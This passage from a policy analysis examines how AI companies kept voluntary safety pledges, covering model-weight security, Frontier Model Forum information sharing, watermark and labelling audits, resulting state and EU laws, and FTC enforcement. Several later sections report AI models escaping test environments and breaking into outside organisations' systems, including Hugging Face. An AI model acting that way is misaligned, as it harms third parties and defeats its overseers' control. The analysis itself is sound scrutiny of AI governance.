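Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of these three measures, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average score was 17 per cent, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. The paper scores Palantir inconsistently, and the average rises to 23 per cent if Palantir gets full marks. Excluding Palantir, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, with two points out of three each.

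Here too, a zero may mean only that a company did not disclose what it did. Some of the 11 companies also had few models of their own to protect. Meta and Stability AI publicly released the weights of many of their models, so they had less reason to describe how they protected model weights.

Full openness could also help thieves. If a company published exactly how fast data can leave its servers before an alarm goes off, a thief would know how slowly to copy the files. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had given public evidence of each measure. A thief gains very little from learning that a company has an insider threat programme. Companies could also let an outside auditor inspect their systems and publish only whether they met a named standard.

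Anthropic has since described its security in more detail. This let outsiders notice when the company narrowed its security standard shortly before launching Claude Opus 4, but they still couldn't tell whether its controls would prevent theft.

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's security when it fails. In 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. In 2026 hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which had endorsed securing model weights as best practice at the Seoul summit. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

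These incidents are good evidence of gaps in AI companies' security, but we can learn little from them about whether companies kept this promise. DeepSeek had not signed the White House or Seoul pledges, and the institute's account of the Mistral theft doesn't mention weights. A careful thief might also leave no public trace. Even the new incident-reporting laws in California and New York treat a breach of weights as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

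### Information sharing

The White House signatories promised only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments. They also promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. All 16 companies got the point for joining one because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the institute.

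The Frontier Model Forum was the companies' main attempt to share information with each other. It began in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure channels between companies, governments and others, and Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. On 28 March 2025, 20 months after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members had signed an agreement covering:

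- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data;
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons or hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members. Some of the delay is understandable, because competitors who exchange confidential information can get into trouble under antitrust law. But the agreement permits sharing and doesn't require it. The Forum has described no penalty for a member that discovers a jailbreak and doesn't tell the others.

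The date also casts doubt on some of the scores in the White House study, because companies got points for belonging to the Forum while it was still working out how to share information. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave Amazon a point for sharing information with other companies because it was a Forum member at the end of 2024. The Forum says that by then it had only tried preliminary briefings on material its members had published, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, and helped to notify researchers at other members.

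In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds. It said that collections of jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

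The Forum didn't say how many warnings members had exchanged, which companies had sent them or how quickly recipients had acted. It gave no example of a company fixing a safeguard because of a rival's warning. Its statement could be true whether the six companies had exchanged warnings every week or only twice. The Forum has good reason to keep the details of an unfixed jailbreak secret, but it could publish how many warnings members exchange each year and how long recipients typically take to block the problem.

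The agreement is also narrower than what the White House signatories had promised. It covers only the Forum's members, which leaves out governments and ten of the sixteen signatories. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members. In February 2026, the Forum was still planning a trial with other frontier companies and new channels to governments. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) said a developer "may" brief the government about a new capability, perhaps informally.

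Companies may share more readily when the information protects their business. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary on business risk, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong, to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The source is weak, but the companies would have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate on this.

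OpenAI says it has "no written requirement to notify any external body" when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute had asked companies, for its summer 2026 index, whether they had a formal policy of notifying outside authorities of such results, even for models they would never release. Google DeepMind cited its framework, which says that it aims to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety.

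OpenAI's answer doesn't prove that it broke the White House pledge, since a promise to "work toward" sharing is very hard to break. OpenAI has also been more open in practice than its policy requires. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, and it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. But it made those decisions case by case, and outsiders wouldn't know if it had decided to say nothing in another case.

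OpenAI's handling of a user's account before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is a troubling example of that discretion, though it concerned the user's conversations and not a dangerous new capability. According to the institute, 12 OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but allegedly rejected the recommendation. Eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI at first said the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and the company promised more flexible criteria for contacting the police.

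### How a label gets lost

The White House signatories promised to develop "robust" ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their systems. They set no deadline. The promise to mark content didn't cover text, and it applied only to systems they introduced after their watermarking was ready.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes the main ways companies can mark an image. One is an invisible watermark, which consists of small changes that people don't notice and only the right software can detect. A company can add it to the finished image or build a pattern into the random noise from which the model starts. Removing the file's metadata doesn't remove the watermark, because it is part of the picture.

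Provenance metadata is information in an image file about the image's origin, such as the AI tool that made it. Anyone can edit or delete ordinary metadata. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), adds a cryptographic signature so that people can detect tampering. The signature can't stop someone from deleting the whole record.

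A company can also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image. A platform can calculate the code for an uploaded image and look for a match, but only if it has access to the company's database.

A label can disappear at any point between the generator and the viewer:

1. A company's model makes the picture. The company's own app may mark it, but another company's app that uses the same model may not.
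2. The user saves the picture, edits it or takes a screenshot. A screenshot copies the visible image but not the original metadata.
3. The user uploads it. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.
4. The platform looks for a mark but may miss it. The press standards body IPTC found that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't reading the metadata field that Meta used.
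5. The platform finds the mark and decides whether to show it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that some platforms use the data internally without displaying it.

Even if each of the five steps kept the label nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only 59 per cent of pictures would reach viewers with a label.

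### What the labelling audits found

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, usually a picture of "a PhD student" and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and read each provider's documentation.

| Kind of generator | Number tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
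|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps using another company's model online | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Tools on the Hugging Face website | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't say whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Of the 50 generators, 19 (38 per cent) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some pictures. Twelve relied at least partly on metadata, which is easy to remove. Nine generators (18 per cent) added a visible label, though the paper's abstract gives 8 per cent. Five of the nine let users remove the label by ticking a box or paying.

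Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, which had signed the White House pledge, all marked the pictures from their own apps in this test. So did four of the other six companies that used their own models. Ten companies are far too few to show that the pledge caused the difference. The bigger problem was that marks often disappeared when other apps used the same models, and the pledge did not clearly cover such cases.

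Platforms did worse. Indicator published 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent correctly. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only material from its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling was still improving.

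A Washington Post test, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, had similar results. None of the platforms the newspaper tested kept a video's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to read.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October, but the two audits used different material, which may explain some of the improvement.

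These results don't directly measure compliance with the White House pledge, which covered marking by the companies that generate content. It didn't require social media platforms to display labels, though several had separately promised to. But the pledge was meant to help viewers tell real pictures from fake ones, and a mark that never reaches them does little to help.

The promise to provide detection tools is easier to judge. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including the White House signatories Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated detector, even though laws requiring one had just taken effect in California and the European Union. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

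EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that Google had offered its SynthID watermarking system earlier, but Meta introduced a detector only around the summer of 2026. If that was Meta's first public detector, it came about three years after the company promised one and close to a legal deadline. The White House text set no date, so the delay wasn't clearly a breach, but it suggests that the promise alone put little pressure on Meta.

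### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

In February 2024, 20 technology companies announced another voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference, and the number of signatories later rose to 27. The signatories, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, wanted to limit convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. More than 40 countries held elections that year.

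In *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), the companies made eight commitments for 2024, again in cautious language. They promised to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content, and said platforms would be "seeking to detect" deceptive material. The Brennan Center (2024), an American law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

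A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies said they had done. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies in May 2024, 85 per cent gave him some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website in September, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center in December.

Companies that reported often left out some of the eight commitments. They addressed an average of 66 per cent of them across the three requests, and even in their replies to Warner, which had no fixed format, the average was 75 per cent. Google described a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, whereas X said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without explaining what they did about it.

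The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so its review measures how well they reported but can't show how well they protected elections. The review found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election, but that doesn't mean the accord prevented such an effect. The difference in response rates suggests that companies pay more attention to a senator who could write legislation than to a non-profit. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

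### Were the checkable promises kept better?

The average White House scores are misleading. They were 92 per cent for labelling, 53 for information sharing and, depending on Palantir's score, 17 or 23 for weight security, so they seem to support the idea that companies keep promises better when outsiders can check them. However, half the companies had no audio or image models and got full marks for labelling by default. The other half averaged 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment, but their scores were based on what they had published. Meta got full marks, yet its platform Instagram later labelled only one in seven of Indicator's test images.

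Companies may have kept their promise to protect model weights better than their promise to label AI-generated content. Weights are extremely valuable to a company, so it has a strong reason to protect them even if nobody is watching. Labels mostly benefit other people, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that companies often want to offer customers images with no sign that AI made them. Whether companies keep a promise could therefore easily depend more on self-interest than on whether outsiders can check.

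There is some evidence that companies keep their promises better when someone checks. Four of the five platforms labelled more AI content in the second Indicator audit than in the first, though they also knew that new laws were coming. All 16 White House signatories joined a forum, which anyone could verify, but joining required very little of them. Companies seem to have been most reliable when a promise was easy to check and required little to keep.

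For a fairer comparison, independent auditors would need to test several companies' model-weight security against the same standard and publish which ones passed. The Frontier Model Forum would also need to publish how many warnings its members exchanged and how often those warnings led to a fix.

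## Did the pledges lead to law or delay it?

Europe, California and New York have turned several of the promises into legal duties. The US Congress had not done so by September 2026, when companies signed another voluntary pledge at the White House. This partly supports both the officials who called the pledges a bridge to law and the sceptics who expected politicians to use them as a reason to wait. The evidence for the officials' view is stronger, although lawmakers seem to have borrowed more from companies' own safety frameworks than from the pledges.

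### What happened to each promise

The first binding rule to follow the White House commitments was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government how they protected its weights and what their red-teaming had found. But a new president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

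The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of three later texts that have lasted longer. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, so Meta still has to comply with them even though it refused to sign.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to a legal summary by Pozza, Scott and White. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

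| Promise of 2023 or 2024 | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Changed: the developer must send it to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary | Tightened: large developers must publish it |
| Report on each new model | Tightened: a report to the AI Office, normally by launch | Tightened: a public report by the day of release |
| Let outsiders test models | Tightened: required, with exceptions | Weakened: developers need only describe how they use outside testers |
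| Stop if the risk stays too high | Kept: proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Dropped |
| Protect model weights | Tightened: name the attackers that the security must stop | Changed: describe the security measures |
| Share information about dangers with governments | Tightened: report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Tightened: report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

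Watermarking is missing from the table because both California and the EU dealt with it in other rules.

Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 didn't clearly break a pledge. SB 53 now sets a deadline for these reports, so a developer that reported that late today on a model covered by the law would be breaking it.

The two American laws omit the pause commitment from Seoul and don't require audits. Early drafts of New York's bill did require them, but the final act leaves them out, along with protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In negotiations with the governor, lawmakers also replaced much of the text with California's and lowered the fines. The version they passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable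 risk of critical harm, and California's law has no such rule.

### Making companies keep their own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. The state can fine a company that promises in its framework to have outside experts test every model before release and then skips one, but it can't fine a rival for skipping outside tests it never promised.

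The law fixes one of the main weaknesses of the Seoul pledge, because a company now faces legal risk if it ignores its own framework. But the company still chooses its own thresholds. The law could even discourage companies from making ambitious promises, since the state can enforce each one.

Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. This lets it promise more in the policy without making every promise enforceable, though that may not be why it keeps them separate. SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say in the policy, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them.

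Verification of compliance is as weak under California's SB 53 as it was under the pledges. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state's attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion.

The fines are also small for the companies that matter most. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of 3 per cent, or $300 million. A company might well risk California's fine to save a few weeks by skipping a test, so the law, like the pledges, probably depends more on embarrassment than on money.

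### Did lawmakers get the ideas from the pledges?

A press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, described the safety practices of leading developers and said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The act's findings state that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into something the public can enforce.

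This is good evidence that companies' voluntary work influenced the law. It is weaker evidence that the pledges did, because Wiener's office credited the developers' own practices and did not name the White House or Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit.

Legislators also didn't need the pledges to think of regulating frontier models. Wiener introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Seoul, and it already required written safety protocols. The European Parliament had voted for duties on the makers of large general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the White House announcement.

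The pledges may have helped legislation more by disappointing people. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts for recommendations, and a California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the group's report, had worked on both Stanford's transparency index and the study that scored companies on the White House commitments, and he knew how patchy voluntary disclosure was. Transparency became the centre of the new bill.

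The link to European law is harder to trace. Under the AI Act, drafters of codes of practice are to take international approaches into account, and the code's rules on safety frameworks and acceptable risk closely resemble the Seoul commitments. But several companies with existing frameworks took part in the consultations, so the drafters could have learned directly from those companies. Working drafts that cited the Seoul commitments beside particular clauses would help show which source the drafters used.

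New York probably took most of the pledges' ideas from California's law. MultiState reports that New York's final act even follows California's definition of which models the law covers.

### What the signatories said about the bills

Companies have a mixed record of supporting bills that required much the same things as the pledges. If they had treated the pledges as a first draft of legislation, they should have supported those bills.

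California's SB 1047 was the first big test of whether the pledges would lead to law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks, take reasonable care to prevent them and be able to shut a model down. One version also required outside audits from 2028, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks, and that differing state laws could slow innovation and drive companies out of California.

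Wiener answered that the bill would require companies to test their most powerful models for dangers, as they had already promised to do. He was using the pledges much as their authors had hoped, because a company that has publicly accepted a duty can't easily call it unreasonable. But the argument didn't persuade the companies. SB 1047 would also have exposed them to lawsuits, so a company could sincerely support testing and still oppose the bill.

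Two signatories were more favourable to the bill. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk of xAI said that California should probably pass it. Newsom then vetoed it, mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He didn't argue that the pledges had made the law unnecessary, so the veto isn't evidence that the pledges blocked it.

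Anthropic publicly backed SB 53 a year later. A California Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business groups, including TechNet, as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill. The analysis notes that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. Large technology companies belong to these groups and can oppose a bill through them without signing a letter themselves.

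In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI was asking California to accept a voluntary arrangement in place of a legal duty. It had a reasonable case, since reporting the same test to three governments adds little safety. But if a company ended its federal agreement, California would have needed another way to hold it to the same standard.

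Companies and their leaders have also spent much more on politics since they signed the pledges. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. They have spent far more on elections. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and campaigned for a single, light set of national rules. It chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

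The lobbying totals include spending on other issues, such as energy and copyright, so they don't show how much anyone spent against a particular safety bill. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Even so, the industry had no single position on what should follow the pledges, since leaders of two companies that had signed the same ones funded opposite sides.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Members of Congress proposed several federal AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress replaced state laws like SB 53 with weaker rules, some of the promises those laws had made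 binding could become voluntary again.

The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a separate bill taken from a broader proposal, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. OpenAI announced its support in September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) explains that the bill would require companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process, which goes well beyond the White House and Seoul pledges.

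OpenAI's support is evidence against the view that companies make promises only to avoid laws. It also fits the company's argument since 2024 that such rules should be federal. But OpenAI took this position after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when new rules looked much more likely, and supporting a bill commits a company to little if the bill never reaches a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. A better test would be whether OpenAI still supported the audits if the bill came close to passing, and whether it spent money to keep them in.

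### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and then released a one-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

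1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
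4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

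The new pledge differs from the first one in several ways:

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Promises | Eight, including watermarks and research | Four, all about control and auditing |
| Role of outsiders | Help to attack models and find flaws | Judge whether the company's controls work |
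| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on new models | A committee of the company's board |
| If a test finds a problem | No promise to act | A promise to fix it |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
| Next step | Officials said they would pursue legislation | Signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to legislate over time |

The 2026 design is better on two points that critics had raised from the start. Companies have promised to fix the problems they find and have accepted outside checks on their controls, including the controls they use during training. The 2023 text had little about test environments, where the Hugging Face break-in started.

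But the public may learn less from the new pledge. In 2023 companies promised to publish the results of their safety tests, whereas the auditors' reports now go to the board. The board, unlike the public, can dismiss a chief executive, but its members also have a duty to the company. And the companies choose their auditors and can replace them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Rubio-Licht two weeks earlier that outside testers can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. In the new pledge companies promise to fix such problems, but it is up to each company to enforce that promise on itself.

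The signatories also promised less than at Seoul in that none of the four layers requires a company to set a danger threshold in advance or to stop if it can't make a model safe enough.

Some companies have acted on the pledge. OpenAI cited its promise to the White House when it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters that the document was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Supporters had said much the same about the pledges in 2023.

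### Congress on the same day

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to promise any legislation after the White House lunch. He instead praised the industry's statement of principles and its "layers of internal and external review". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

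In the Senate that day, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

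This looks very much like what the sceptics had predicted. Johnson answered questions about regulation by citing the companies' promises. Soon afterwards, Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of profit.

Yet the Joint Commitment probably didn't prevent a law that week. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Cruz's stated reasons for objecting were unrelated to the companies' promises. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said that federal rules also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working with Republican and Democratic colleagues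 on a separate bill about catastrophic risks.

The pledge may have mattered more afterwards, by making it easier for undecided members to leave the issue alone. Showing this would require finding members who had been ready to vote for a bill but changed their minds because of the pledge. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, pointed to the opposite possibility, suggesting that legislators could learn from the rules companies thought they could accept, perhaps through some form of certification. If Congress later passes a law with the same four layers as the Joint Commitment, the commitment will look much more like a first draft of that law.

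### When a broken promise is deception

Commentators suggested in 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken pledge as deception. The agency has already done this with companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead consumers.
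2. A consumer acting reasonably would have understood the claim in that way.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company tells customers that outside experts test every new model for weapons risks before release. A hospital chooses its model partly for that reason, and the company then releases the next version without the tests. The FTC would have a fairly good case, because the claim was specific and false, and it affected a purchase.

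Most of the pledges would be much harder to use. A company that promised to "work toward" sharing information can say that it did. It could argue that the White House text didn't influence anyone's choice, since the public may never have read it. The 2023 pledges were to last until similar regulations came into force, and the text doesn't make clear whether a state law would count, so the company could also say that its pledge had expired. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, is harder to accuse of deceiving later customers.

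For the Joint Commitment, the matter depends on how a reasonable customer would understand the company's own claims, including any it later makes in advertisements about its auditors, and not on Trump's phrase "morally binding".

Even if the FTC won a case, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it could get an order and then seek large penalties if the company violated it. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

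In 2026 the FTC began to investigate AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an account from one person familiar with the investigation. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

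The request for marketing materials is the most relevant part, because the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. They don't show that either company deceived anyone, and the reports don't say that the FTC is examining the pledges.

The FTC could also win a case without relying on a company's promise. It can act against "unfair" practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It might use this power against a company it accused of carelessly letting its models attack other people's computers, but such a case would provide little evidence about whether voluntary pledges are enforceable. The first real test of that would be a complaint in which the FTC quoted a pledge and alleged that it was deceptive.

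A private lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in also depends, as reported, on what the models did rather than on a broken promise. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a California law against unauthorised access to computers.

### The European Commission's powers

Unlike the pledges, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the requirement that developers of the most powerful ones assess and reduce the risks. The office can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

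The EU's AI Office has begun by requesting information from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations' systems, and both had voluntarily given the office some documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three subjects appear in some form in the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Unlike the pledges, the requests are backed by fines for companies that refuse to answer or give misleading information.

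Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

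The Act may not cover the escapes. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies to them. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with risks that may come from "development" as well as from sale and use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

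The companies that signed the Joint Commitment, a one-page American pledge with no penalties, promised controls during training. If the lawyers are right, the pledge therefore covers a danger that Europe's binding law does not. But if the Commission is right, it could require companies to take precautions in their own test environments and fine them if they don't.

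## How much would companies have done anyway?

When the first companies signed the White House commitments, the law firm Slaughter and May remarked that they would already be red-teaming their models before release. If so, even a perfect record on red-teaming would be poor evidence that the pledge worked. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without signing. Nobody can observe what a company would have done, so researchers have to estimate it. They can:

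- compare companies that signed with companies that didn't;
- compare what companies did before the pledge with what they did afterwards;
- look for documents in which a company gives the pledge as its reason for doing something.

Comparing signatories with other companies can mislead because the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the pledge. Comparisons of company behavior before and after a pledge have a similar problem, since laws and markets also change over time. Companies' own statements can mislead too, because a company may cite a pledge mainly to look good. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest commitment to study because anyone can find out who signed, who published and when.

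### Comparing signatories with non-signatories

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index recorded whether nine companies had signed at Seoul and whether they had published a framework:

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Z.ai, Mistral |
| Did not sign | None | DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Five of the seven signatories had published a framework and neither of the two non-signatories had, but this pattern could be due to chance. Suppose signing had no effect and any five of the nine companies were equally likely to publish. There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, and 21 of them include only signatories, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in six. Researchers usually want a probability of one in 20 or less before they rule out chance.

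The case is weaker still without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which, as METR noted, had published before Seoul. Of the six companies left, two of the four signatories had published, and neither of the two non-signatories had. If two of the six were picked at random, both would be signatories 40% of the time (6 of the 15 possible pairs).

Google DeepMind is a debatable case because it published only days before the summit and presumably knew what the pledge would contain. If we include it again, chance would produce the pattern in 10 of 35 arrangements, which is still far too often to rule out chance.

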